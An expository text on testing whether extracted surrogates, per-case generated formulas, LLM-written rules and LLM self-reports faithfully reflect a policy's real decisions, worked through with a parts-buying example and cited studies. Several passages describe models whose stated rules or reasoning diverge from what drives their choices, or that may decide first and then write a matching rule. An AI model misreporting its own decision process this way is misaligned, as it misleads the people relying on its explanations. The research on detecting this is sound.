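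Farooq and Iqbal fitted a tree to each drone's network. Each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes, and the trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of held-out decisions. Nobody could understand a tree that large as a whole, so they suggest that auditors examine only the 8 to 15 nodes that matter for collisions. They then translated the trees into a form that PRISM, a program for calculating the probabilities of events, could check against 18 requirements.

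The results met 16 requirements, including all five for safety. For example, the calculated probability of a collision during a run was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. But the drones reached all three targets in only 43.8% of runs, short of the required 50%, and didn't divide up roles as much as required.

PRISM checked a probabilistic model built from the trees rather than the trees themselves. At each leaf, the model takes the tree's action with a probability based on how often that leaf was right, 94% on average, and otherwise takes a random action. To keep the calculation manageable, the model includes only two drones at a time and replaces the others with statistical summaries of their behavior. The proofs were therefore about this model, while the networks remained the policy in the simulation. Farooq and Iqbal did not deploy the networks, the trees, or the model on real drones.

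Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge this, and ran the networks for 10,000 simulated episodes to see whether the results carried over. The networks collided in 0.2% of episodes and reached all the targets in 48.2%. The collision figures are reassuringly close, but the evidence about the networks comes from the simulation and would be just as strong without the trees. Farooq and Iqbal also report this comparison for only three of the five safety requirements.

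One of the paper's safety margins doesn't hold up. For seven drones, it estimates an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair. With 21 pairs, the total could reach 1.68 points, which would exceed the 1% limit on collision risk by itself, yet the paper describes this error as leaving the risk well below the limit.

### Why proofs and test results don't carry over

The analyst's formula provably never accepts an offer above €184. Same-day delivery contributes 0.4 to the sum, so the price value must be at least 1/6 to reach 0.5, and that corresponds to a price of about €183. But the network's decisions differ from the formula's on 3% of offers, and the proof doesn't rule out that the network would accept one of these at €190. The company therefore has no guarantee that purchases will stay within the €184 limit while the network does the buying.

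Test results also fail to carry over from the network to the formula. Suppose the company tested the network on 50 offers of absurdly cheap parts, and it refused them all as likely fakes. The formula would accept all 50, because any price of €100 or less contributes 0.6 by itself.

Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node decision tree from a network that plays a simplified version of Pong, where the player has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. Both the network and the tree played perfectly in tests. Because the ball and paddle follow linear rules within each region of the tree, a solver could search all the permitted starting positions for one from which the tree loses. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. The network did not lose from that position. It may lose from others, but the researchers had no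 way to check.

A proof about the tree can tell us something about the network if the difference between them has a known limit. Farooq and Iqbal give a bound of this kind. Two policies that start in the same state behave identically until they first disagree, and after that anything might happen. If they disagree on a share ε of decisions and a run lasts H steps, then

network's risk ≤ tree's risk + H × ε

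With 200 steps and ε = 0.021, the bound on the collision risk is 0.003 + 4.2, or about 420%. Farooq and Iqbal point out that this bound is uninformative, since no probability exceeds 100%. To guarantee a risk below 1%, ε would have to be at most 0.000035, or 35 disagreements in a million decisions. That limit would apply to the five drones combined, because any of them could be the first to depart from its tree.

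The bound is so weak because it assumes that any disagreement could be disastrous. Only 7% of the disagreements happened when another drone was within two cells, which probably explains why the collision rates were so similar, though this has not been proven.

Tighter limits are possible when actions are quantities, such as a steering angle. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if two policies' actions never differ by more than ε in any state, their expected safety costs differ by at most C√ε, where C depends on the system. This result requires several assumptions about how the system behaves. An average error over recorded states is not enough to apply it, because the average doesn't limit the largest difference. The result is also little help when the choice is between "accept" and "refuse", because those actions can't differ by a small amount.

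Two policies can earn equal returns and still differ in ways that matter. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a tree to replace a network that balances a pole. The network holds the pole almost still, while the tree switches between fixed pushes and makes it sway. The study therefore measures how far the pole leans and how often the push changes direction, since rapid switching could wear out a real motor. In Bastani and colleagues' work on a similar task, a tree and a network both earned perfect scores, which required only that the pole not fall. Neither was stable in the engineering sense of settling at the upright position.

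### The order of work for a replacement

A company that wants to replace its network should do things in this order:

1. Extract the function, and finish any pruning and rounding before testing it.
2. Compare returns. Run the function and the network from the same starting situations, and look at the worst runs as well as the average. The parts buyer has an extra difficulty here. It knows how the parts it bought turned out, but not the ones the network refused, so it may have to order a few of those to see whether the formula was right to accept them.
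3. Verify the extracted function against the mistakes that would be unacceptable, together with anything that can override it. In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a table of if-then rules controls part of a mobile phone network, but a separate safety component can change the table's choice before the system acts. A proof about the table alone would not cover the system's actions.
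4. Deploy that same function. If the verified formula has a threshold of 0.497 and someone types 0.5 into the purchasing system, the company is running a policy that nobody has checked.
5. Retest after every edit, however small.

The last step, retesting after an edit, is tempting to skip because edits are so easy. Kohler and colleagues extracted a Python program that played the submarine game Seaquest but rarely brought the divers it had collected to the surface, because the game didn't reward it. They added one line at the top that made the submarine go up when a certain diver variable was positive. The edited program saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, compared with 18.6% before. But a line at the top takes priority over every rule below it, including any that avoid enemies, so a retest has to cover more than the behavior the edit was meant to fix.

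Their Pong program had a different fault. It relied partly on the opponent's height on the screen, which nearly always matched the ball's. After they replaced the opponent's height with the ball's, the program played as well as before in the normal game and no longer did badly in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

Bastani and colleagues repaired their simplified Pong in two ways. In one, they added a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in the region where the tree had failed. In the other, they made the paddle slightly longer, which changes the game rather than the policy. The old verification result no longer applied after either change, so they ran the solver again each time. Both times, it took less than five seconds to prove that the tree never loses.

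## When a new function is generated for each case

If no single formula can replace the network buyer, the company can keep a network and have it generate a new formula for each offer. The network reads the offer and outputs one weight for price and one for delivery. The purchasing program then applies the formula with the same threshold of 0.5.

The resulting per-case function is executed, but it is the policy for one offer only. The full policy also includes the network that sets the weights, which may be very different for the next offer. If a function is written once for all inputs, a supplier can use it to work out how the company would treat an offer nobody has made yet. With a per-case function, the supplier would also need to know how the weights will change.

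### Survey answers and satellite images

Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, split the input into context and attributes. A network reads the context and generates a simple model, which then predicts from the attributes. In one task, the system had to predict whether a cluster of households in Uganda was poor, using satellite images of the cluster as the context and 65 survey variables as the attributes.

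The network tended to pick one of two linear models, one mainly for urban areas and the other mainly for rural ones. The models gave quite different weights to factors such as the reliability of the water source. The system classified 81.5% of the 142 test clusters correctly, compared with 75.7% for a single formula based on the survey and 77.4% for an ordinary network that received both kinds of data. The lead over the ordinary network is about six clusters.

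Splitting the input keeps the survey out of the network, so changing a survey answer can't change the weights. For a given set of images, the generated model is therefore the complete policy for every possible set of answers. This isn't true of the company's new system, where the price and delivery time affect both the weights and the sum.

*Contextualized Policy Recovery* (2023) imitates medical decisions in the same way, by generating a simple policy for each context. These policies determine the model's outputs, but they are only an account of how the doctors decide.

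### Why any function can be written this way

Let x be the list of input values and θ(x) the list of weights that the network generates for them. The system's output is

f(x) = θ(x)·x

where the dot means multiplying each value by its weight and adding up the results. This looks like a simple formula, but if the network can generate any weights at all, the form rules out almost nothing. Take any function g, however complicated, and set

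θ(x) = g(x) x / ‖x‖²

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared input values, which is the same as x·x. Then

θ(x)·x = g(x) (x·x) / ‖x‖² = g(x)

This works for every input except one that is all zeros, and that exception disappears if the network also generates a constant. So even if g were an enormous network, each of its outputs would still come with a tidy list of weights. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) therefore call the unrestricted version "surely no more interpretable" than any deep network in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*.

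Suppose x = (2, 1) and g(x) = 3. The squared values add up to 5, so the weights are 3 × (2, 1) / 5 = (1.2, 0.6). Other weights give the same output:

| Weights | Sum | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.6) | 2.4 + 0.6 = 3 | Both inputs matter, the first more |
| (0, 3) | 0 + 3 = 3 | Only the second input matters |
| (1.5, 0) | 3 + 0 = 3 | Only the first input matters |

The system could execute any of these and produce the same output for this input. To choose between them, we need to know what g does for other inputs. If g adds the two values, raising the second from 1 to 1.1 raises the output to 3.1. The weights in the table give 3.06, 3.3 and 3 for this new input. Weights of (1, 1) give 3 for the original input and 3.1 for the new one.

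The same problem arises for surrogates. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) describes a loan applicant whose interest rate is 8%. The paper's explanation attributes −3 percentage points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history, but −1 and +9 would also add up to 8. The method considers only short formulas that reproduce the model's output for the case, and looks for the one with the smallest error on similar cases.

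### Penalizing weights that shift

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola restrict the weights during training. When an input value changes, the output of θ(x)·x changes for two reasons: the formula multiplies a different value by the old weight, and the network generates new weights. A reader who looks only at the weights will miss the second effect, so they add a penalty that pushes it toward zero. In the simplest case the penalty is

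‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

where ∇f(x), the gradient, lists how fast the output changes as each input changes. If f adds two values, the gradient is (1, 1). Weights of (1, 1) have no penalty, whereas (1.2, 0.6) has a penalty of 0.45 and (0, 3) a penalty of 2.24.

The penalty makes the weights a guide to how small changes in the input would affect the output. It seemed to reduce accuracy only slightly. In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reported 99.11% accuracy on handwritten digits without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty they tried.

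For images, their network assigns weights to a few learned "concepts" rather than to single pixels, and the penalty doesn't keep those concepts stable. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) found that small changes to an image could greatly alter the concepts while the output stayed the same and the weights barely changed.

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that some later designs also dropped the original penalty, and they warn that unconstrained weights may reflect spurious correlations. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) uses a self-explaining network as a policy and retains a stability term. Readers can therefore learn little from the label "self-explaining" until the developers specify how they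 constrained the weights.

### Choosing from a fixed dictionary

Contextual explanation networks can restrict the weights with a dictionary, a fixed list of simple models that the system learns in training. For each case, the network assigns every model a share, and the shares add up to one. The generated function is the average of the models, weighted by their shares. Suppose the company's dictionary contained only the weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). The weight on price would then always be between 0.4 and 0.8, so the network could never generate weights of (0, 3).

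A reader can inspect the whole dictionary before any case comes in. The dictionary for Uganda had 16 models, and the network mainly used two of them. *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2018) reports the same pattern with a dictionary of 32.

Even with a dictionary, the network can still decide the case by itself. If the images alone reveal which households are poor, the network can learn to pick one model whenever the answer is "poor" and another whenever it is "not poor". The survey answers then have little effect on the result, although the formula still multiplies them by weights. The two-stage text classifier that Jacovi and Goldberg describe has the same weakness, since its choice of words could reveal the label.

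To discourage this, Al-Shedivat and colleagues propose rewarding the system during training when the choice of model leaves the answer uncertain. They measure this uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no answer is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the choice of model determines the answer. They report entropies of about 77% and 72% for the two Uganda models, presumably as percentages of the 1-bit maximum, and say these values make them confident in the explanations.

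These figures are less reassuring than they look. An entropy of 0.77 bits corresponds to a split of about 77 to 23, and 0.72 bits to a split of about 80 to 20. Someone who knew only which model the network had picked could therefore guess the answer correctly almost 80% of the time, and the whole system managed 81.5%. They also prove a lower bound on how much the attributes contribute to accuracy:

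(δ − 1) / log|Y| − ε

Here δ is a lower limit on the entropy, |Y| is the number of possible answers, and ε is the error rate. With two possible answers, δ can't exceed 1, so the bound is never above zero and guarantees nothing. Shuffling the survey answers among clusters that received the same model would be a more direct check. If accuracy hardly fell, the survey answers would be contributing little.

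### The comparison with LIME

LIME is a popular method for explaining one prediction of a trained network. It alters the input many times, records the network's outputs, and fits a linear formula to them, giving the most weight to the altered inputs closest to the original. The formula is a surrogate that approximates the network but doesn't produce its prediction, even though it looks like the output of a contextual explanation network.

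Al-Shedivat and colleagues compared LIME with contextual explanation networks on handwritten digits and film reviews. The explanations had to use simplified features, such as the pixels of a shrunken image or the topics of a review. The researchers added random noise to these features but still gave the networks the clean images and text. LIME's formulas matched the networks' predictions almost perfectly, even when the features were little more than noise. The contextual explanation networks made more errors as the noise increased. The results were similar when the researchers removed features at random.

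So a LIME formula can have high fidelity even if its features contain almost no information. With a contextual explanation network, poor features can lead to poor predictions, because the system has to predict with the formula it generates. But they don't always. The network still received the clean image, so it could have identified the digit and encoded the answer in its choice of model. The rising error rates suggest that it did not do so here, at least not fully. In another system, high accuracy might mean either that the features are good or that the formula ignores them.

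Al-Shedivat and colleagues also prove that LIME recovers a contextual explanation network's generated weights if the weights change slowly and LIME samples close enough to the case. LIME is less reliable for models in general. Koriche and colleagues found that its formulas systematically failed to reproduce the model's prediction even for the case they were supposed to explain.

### One shared network for all the weights

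Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, train a single network to generate a linear formula in the table's columns for each row. The main gain is speed. For a dataset of 1,000 credit applicants, their system took 0.01 seconds, whereas SHAP took 17.69 seconds to explain a similar network. Across 35 datasets, they found no statistically significant difference in performance between their system and an ordinary network of similar design.

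They also argue that a shared network learns to generate similar formulas for similar cases. To test this, they used a toy dataset of points in two interlocking half-moons and applied the formula generated for each point to its neighbours from both classes. The formulas classified 84% of neighbours correctly when applied to 10 neighbours and 77% when applied to 200, where guessing would give 50%.

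Later work found that sharing a network is not enough to ensure that the generated weights are the true ones. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the output is exactly x₁ + 3x₂. For the input (2, 4) the output is 14, and the network can produce it with the true weights of 1 and 3 or with weights of 7 and 0.

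Kadra and colleagues penalize the sum of the weights' absolute values to keep the formulas short. Hammer and colleagues point out that this makes the problem worse. Their example doesn't quite show this, because weights of 7 and 0 have a larger penalty than weights of 1 and 3. Weights of 0 and 3.5 would show it, since they also give 14 and have a smaller penalty than 1 and 3.

They then trained a network on data generated by 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, plus a little noise, and examined the formula for one test case. The last column shows a version with their remedy.

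| | True value | Original method | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Weight on x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Weight on x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Average squared error, all test cases | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

The original method predicted almost as well as the noise allows, yet a reader of its formula would conclude that neither input mattered. The penalty probably explains this. Both inputs were close to zero in this case, so relying almost entirely on the constant gave the right output, about 0.6, with the smallest penalty. The absolute values in the generated formula add up to 0.61, compared with 2.54 in the true one. This is one case from one training run, and with another type of network the weights were much closer to the true ones, at 0.49 and 0.70.

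The remedy adds a second penalty. For each training case, it creates new points between that case and similar ones, applies the original case's formula to them, and penalizes any difference from the full network's output. On seven real datasets, the average score for ranking cases correctly rose from 0.808 to 0.818, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Plain logistic regression, which uses one formula for every case, averaged 0.820. This is a reason for a company with similar data to try a single formula before building a system that generates one for each case.

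For yes-or-no decisions, the new points lie between cases with the same answer, so this training may reveal less about what would turn a refusal into an acceptance. *HyConEx* (Marszalek, Movsum-zada and colleagues, 2025) focuses on that question and illustrates that moving a case in the direction of its generated weights does not always change the network's decision. Its method trains the weights to point to a nearby, realistic case that the full network would classify differently.

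### The neighbourhood test

Anyone who can run the system can test a generated function without knowing how the developers trained it:

1. Save the function generated for one case, and hold it fixed.
2. Change the input by a small, realistic amount, such as €5 or one day.
3. Run the whole system on the changed input, letting it generate a new function.
4. Compare its output with the output of the saved function.
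5. Repeat with larger changes until the two no longer agree.

Suppose the company's network reads an offer of €130 with delivery in six days and generates weights of 0.2 for price and 1.1 for delivery. The price value is 0.7 and the delivery value is 0.4, so the sum is 0.14 + 0.44 = 0.58. Suppose also that the generated weights vary from offer to offer, but the sum always equals that of the old formula, which has weights of 0.6 for price and 0.4 for delivery.

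| Offer | Saved function | Whole system |
|---|---|---|
| €130, six days | 0.58, accept | 0.58, accept |
| €145, six days | 0.55, accept | 0.49, refuse |
| €130, seven days | 0.47, refuse | 0.54, accept |

The program used the weights 0.2 and 1.1 to accept the original offer. But a supplier who relied on those weights might raise the price by €15 and lose the order, or pay for faster shipping to avoid a one-day delay that the company would have accepted.

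The tester should compare the sums as well as the decisions. Small changes rarely flip a decision, so a function that always repeats the original decision would seem to do well. The near-zero weights that Hammer and colleagues found could pass such a test. The tester should also include changes that do flip the system's decision, and count how many of these flips the saved function predicts.

If the system has a separate context, as in the Uganda example, the tester has to change that too. Changing only the survey answers would give perfect agreement, because the network would generate the same model every time.

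How far a good formula remains accurate depends on the function it approximates. For 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, a formula with the true local weights is off by exactly the product of the two changes, so the error is 0.01 when both inputs rise by 0.1 and 1 when both rise by 1. With the near-zero weights, the error is about 0.17 when both inputs rise by 0.1. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves more generally that a gradient gives little information about a function that could have any smooth shape, but becomes informative if the function is known to have low slopes and little curvature.

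Faithfulness is a matter of degree, so reporting how far a case can change before the function stops predicting the decision is more useful than reporting a pass or a fail. For example, the company could tell a supplier that the weights predict its decisions for price changes of up to €10 and delays of up to a day, if the test showed that.

The result applies only to the network the company tested. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that two equally accurate models can give contradictory explanations for the same input. It addresses this by having every training run use the same library of concepts. That makes the explanations easier to compare, but the runs still produce different parameters, so a retrained network needs a new test.

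### When a language model writes a rule for each request

Suppose a language model replaces the network. It reads each offer and writes a rule, which an ordinary program then applies. For the offer of €130 with delivery in six days, it writes "accept if the price is at most €150 and delivery takes at most seven days", and the program accepts. Unlike the chat buyer's statement about its weights, this rule produces the decision.

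But countless rules would accept this offer, just as countless pairs of weights gave an output of 3. The model might in effect decide to accept the offer first and then write a rule that accepts it. The program would run that rule exactly as written, so checking the execution would not reveal that the decision came before the rule.

In the neighbourhood test, the tester saves the rule and changes the delivery time to eight days. The saved rule refuses the changed offer because it allows at most seven days. The model then reads the same offer and writes a new rule, "accept if the price is at most €140 and delivery takes at most ten days", and the program accepts. The seven-day limit in the function executed for the original offer therefore did not limit what the company buys.

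Language models often give different answers to the same request, so the tester should first have the model write, say, ten rules for the unchanged offer. If three of them reject delivery in eight days and seven accept it, the limit varies by chance, and one disagreement after a change means little. A company that logs its rules can also apply each one to the other logged offers, without calling the model again, to see whether the rules amount to a consistent policy.

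Restrictions like those on networks are possible here too. The company could tell the model what the department needs and how urgently, but hide the offer until the model has written the rule. The model then can't tailor the rule to the offer, and the rule is the policy for every offer the company judges in that context. Alternatively, the company could have the model choose from ten approved rules. This limits what the company might do, but if the model sees the offer first, it can still choose a rule for the answer that rule gives on that offer.

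The test only works if there is a written rule to hold fixed. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) treats networks that generate a model's parameters from context as a bridge to in-context learning, in which a language model adapts to the material in its prompt. A language model given fifty past purchases and asked to judge the next offer may adapt in a similar way, but it doesn't output a function that a tester could save and apply to another offer.

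## When a model states the rule it follows

The chat buyer outputs a formula that weights price at 0.6 and delivery at 0.4, but nothing runs this formula. It is an account of the model, like the analyst's formula for the network buyer, except that it comes from the model itself, which may or may not have some access to how it decides. To test for such access, researchers have trained models to follow a known rule, checked that they follow it, and then asked them to state it.

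### Rules that a model could follow but not state

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, used rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'" to label short strings of words as true or false. They trained GPT-3 on labeled examples until it followed ten kinds of rule more than 90% of the time, even on inputs designed to confuse it, such as strings with misspelled words. When they asked it to state the rules in its own words, it got none right. After further training on correct explanations of other rules, it still got none right for seven of the ten kinds, and it got more than 15% right for only one.

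Many of the wrong answers after this training were close to correct, naming the right word but the wrong rule. When the rule was that the input ends with "sharp", the model answered that the input contains "sharp" and a noun. When the rule was that "throw" appears at least three times, it answered that the input repeats "throw". That answer is wrong only for strings in which "throw" appears exactly twice, so a test without such strings would have missed the error.

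GPT-4 did much better in another version of the test, correctly stating 72% of the rules of the three kinds it followed best. But its prompt included the labeled examples, so it could have worked out the rule from them without knowing how it had labeled new strings. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate these possibilities. They count an explanation as faithful if it accurately describes the model's behavior on a wide enough range of inputs, which amounts to requiring high fidelity. They point out that a model that passes every test for "contains 'lizard'" might be using "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'" ("zyrpluk" is a word they made up).

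### Training a model on random weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, kept the examples out of the prompt and asked for weights instead of word rules. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as follows:

1. Invent 100 characters who each make one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, always chooses between two condos, which differ in five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height.
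2. For each character, draw five random weights between −100 and +100, one per attribute.
3. Work out which option each character would choose from 50 pairs, by comparing weighted sums, and train the model on the resulting 5,000 choices. The weights themselves never appear in the training data.
4. Have the model make 50 new choices for each character, and estimate the weights it is using by logistic regression.
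5. In separate conversations, ask the model how heavily it weights each attribute, and average ten answers.
6. Correlate the reported weights with the estimated ones.

The logistic regression in step 4 looks for the weights that best predict the model's choices. It puts the chance of choosing option A over option B at

1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = w₁d₁ + … + w₅d₅ + a constant

Each d is the difference between A and B on one attribute, as a fraction of that attribute's range, and each w is the estimated weight. If w₁ is large and positive, the model strongly prefers options with more of the first attribute.

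The weights are random so that common sense can't produce the right answers. Macbeth is as likely to want a cramped condo with low ceilings as a spacious one, so a model that assumed he likes space would be wrong about half the time. The separate conversations stop the model from reading its own choices and inferring the weights from them.

Training may not fully replace a model's ordinary preferences, so common sense could still have helped a little. To check this, Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original models, before any of this training. The original models' answers had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the trained models were using, compared with 0.54 and 0.50 for the trained models' own answers.

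The researchers then trained the models to report their weights. They gave the models the correct weights for half the characters, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with the halves swapped. They also tested the models on 100 new characters for whom they had provided no example choices. For these characters, the models used whatever weights they already had, for example when guessing which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer.

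| Correlation between reported and estimated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, before training to report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random weights, after training to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights the models already had, before | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights the models already had, after | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The training therefore improved the models' reports about weights that nobody had trained them to adopt. For GPT-4o, the reported weights accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the estimated weights before this training and about half afterwards. In similar studies of people, the highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues knew of was about 0.80.

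The last two rows are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the first two, because their weights aren't random. Common sense about cereal could guide a model's choices and its report separately. Training might also have taught the models how to use the scale, so that, for instance, they give noise a weight of −80 where they would previously have written 80 to mean "important". Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting.

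### Where an accurate report comes from

Even with random weights, a report can be accurate without depending on the process it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, give the example of training a model to take risks. The training may make the model risk-seeking and also separately store the fact "I am risk-seeking". If the preference disappeared, the model would still report it. They think the 2025 experiment has this problem too, and that stored facts are more likely to fail in situations unlike the training data.

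Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the difference inside the network. They define faithfulness as the correlation between the weights estimated from a model's choices and the weights it reports. They call a report grounded if the process it describes causes the report. A report based on a correct stored fact would score well on faithfulness but would not be grounded. They call a report introspection only if it is both faithful and grounded.

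They repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, training it only on choices and not on reports. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well long before it could accurately report how it was choosing. In a copy saved early in training, the estimated weights correlated at 0.82 with the characters' true weights, but the reported weights correlated at only 0.25 with the estimated ones. In a later copy, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The two copies chose about equally well, so the quality of their choices did not show whether their reports were accurate.

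Smaller versions learned to choose about as well but never learned to report their weights accurately. For two of them, the correlation between reported and estimated weights was negative, so believing the reports would have been worse than having none. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation. In another family, Gemma 4, some training runs of the largest model led to accurate reports and others didn't.

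To see what had changed, they trained 32 new pairs of models, building one model in each pair on the early copy and the other on the late copy. They estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The similarity, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Reporting relied most on layer 38 of the network's 64 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

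This suggests that accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. In an intervention that supports this, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the training's effect on the other task returned. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

The method can't yet certify an individual model, because the similarity scores of the two groups overlap. Across 100 characters in one model, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was only about 0.2. Atkinson and colleagues also suggest that an accurate reporter with a low similarity score might be a "correct confabulator", whose answers are right for reasons unrelated to how it decides.

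### The regression is also an account

In all these experiments, "the weights the model uses" come from a regression, which is a surrogate for the model, so comparing them with a self-report means comparing two accounts of the same model. When researchers have trained random weights into the model, they can check that the regression comes close to those weights, which gives some assurance that the surrogate is accurate. They have no known weights to check against when they study a model's ordinary preferences. A mismatch between the regression and the self-report could then mean that the report is wrong, or that the model doesn't add up weighted attributes at all.

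In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between options with four attributes, such as drugs rated for safety and efficacy. Their regression, which they are careful to call an "operational reconstruction", predicted 80.4% of new choices. The attribute that a model named as most important matched the regression's top attribute in only 61.0% of cases, but in many of the mismatches the regression's top two attributes were close. When the top attribute was far ahead of the next one, only 11% of cases were mismatches.

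In 314 cases where the regression and the model's stated rule identified different attributes, the researchers then removed each attribute from the prompt in turn. Removing the regression's attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the stated one changed it in 36.0%. The regression was therefore better at identifying attributes that affected the choice. Some of these changes were probably chance, since two answers to the same problem in the main experiment agreed only about 73% of the time when the researchers reordered the prompt or simply asked again.

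A regression can also miss influences that the analyst didn't think to include. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that models' stated reasons broadly tracked what drove their choices, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. But a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the measured influence, and at most 0.7% of the stated reasons mentioned it. Brand accounted for 2.0%, yet one model mentioned it in as many as 55% of its reasons. An analyst who chose the regression's variables from the models' own explanations would have included brand and probably left out list position.

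### Using a self-report to predict decisions

It is possible to test a self-report without a regression, by checking whether it helps anyone predict the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for 18 models on tasks such as judging from a short description whether a patient has heart disease. Other models saw each answer and predicted what the first model would say about a similar patient, once with its explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

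(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, that is 4 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the score is 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also raised accuracy more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger, which is some evidence of self-knowledge.

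However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It went straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

Models are worse at saying exactly where their decision boundary lies. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models by asking each for the smallest change to an input that would reverse its decision. On a task about people's incomes, the proposed changes reversed the decision only 36% of the time on average. When the models were asked for any change that would work, 97% of their proposals succeeded, but most were much larger than necessary. No model found the smallest change in more than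 32% of cases on any task. These models are now old, but a supplier who asks the chat buyer how much cheaper a part would have to be should still submit the new price in a fresh conversation before relying on the answer.

### Reasoning written before the action

The chat buyer could also write out its reasoning before it answers, and the written steps might then help determine the decision. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define what this would require of robots and self-driving cars. Their driving system looks at a camera image, writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision such as "lane keeping", and then outputs a path for the car. The reasoning is mechanistically faithful if the image affects the action only through these written steps. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car's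 path must turn right, with no separate influence from the image returning it to the lane.

The formula, taken literally, lets the path depend only on the last written decision. That seems too strict, because "turn right" doesn't specify how sharply the road bends, which the system has to get from the image. A more practical requirement would let the system take such details from the image but not use the image to override the decision.

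Foutter and colleagues stress that a match between reasoning and action is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness but not sufficient. A system could compute its path directly from the image and write matching reasoning alongside it. A mismatch is more informative, as when one system wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist, then planned a path on which it sped up.

Foutter and colleagues trained a system to keep its reasoning and actions consistent. In tests on German roads, all of its steps were consistent in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a system trained only to plan accurate paths. This higher consistency doesn't show that the reasoning controlled the path. In 66 scenes with added hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, the system's reasoning and path were both appropriate 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the best other system, a difference of about two scenes.

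The company could run an edit test on the chat buyer's reasoning by overwriting one of its written steps. Suppose the model writes that the delivery value is 0.4, that 0.42 + 0.16 = 0.58, and that it therefore accepts. The company changes the delivery value to 0.1 and lets the model continue from there. If the written steps control the decision, the model should now get 0.46 and refuse. Changing only the final sum would be a poorer test, because the model might correct the faulty arithmetic.

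### A buyer that reports 60 and 40

Suppose the chat buyer answers without written reasoning, and an analyst has it judge several hundred offers. A logistic regression puts its chance of accepting an offer at 1 / (1 + e^−z), where

z = 9 × price value + 11 × delivery value − 10

The model is at least as likely to accept as to refuse when z is zero or more. Dividing by 20 turns this into a more familiar rule:

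0.45 × price value + 0.55 × delivery value ≥ 0.5

The model's stated weights are 60 for price and 40 for delivery, but its choices imply 45 and 55. If price and delivery are each scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the two formulas agree on 106 of the 121 possible offers, or 88%. But the correlation between the two pairs of weights is −1, because they rank price and delivery in opposite order. A supplier therefore can't use the correlation between weights to judge how often the stated formula will predict the decision.

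The analyst can look for offers on which the formulas disagree and the regression is fairly confident:

| Offer | Stated formula | Formula implied by choices | Estimated chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| €110, ten days | 0.54, accept | 0.405, refuse | 13% |
| €190, same day | 0.46, refuse | 0.595, accept | 87% |

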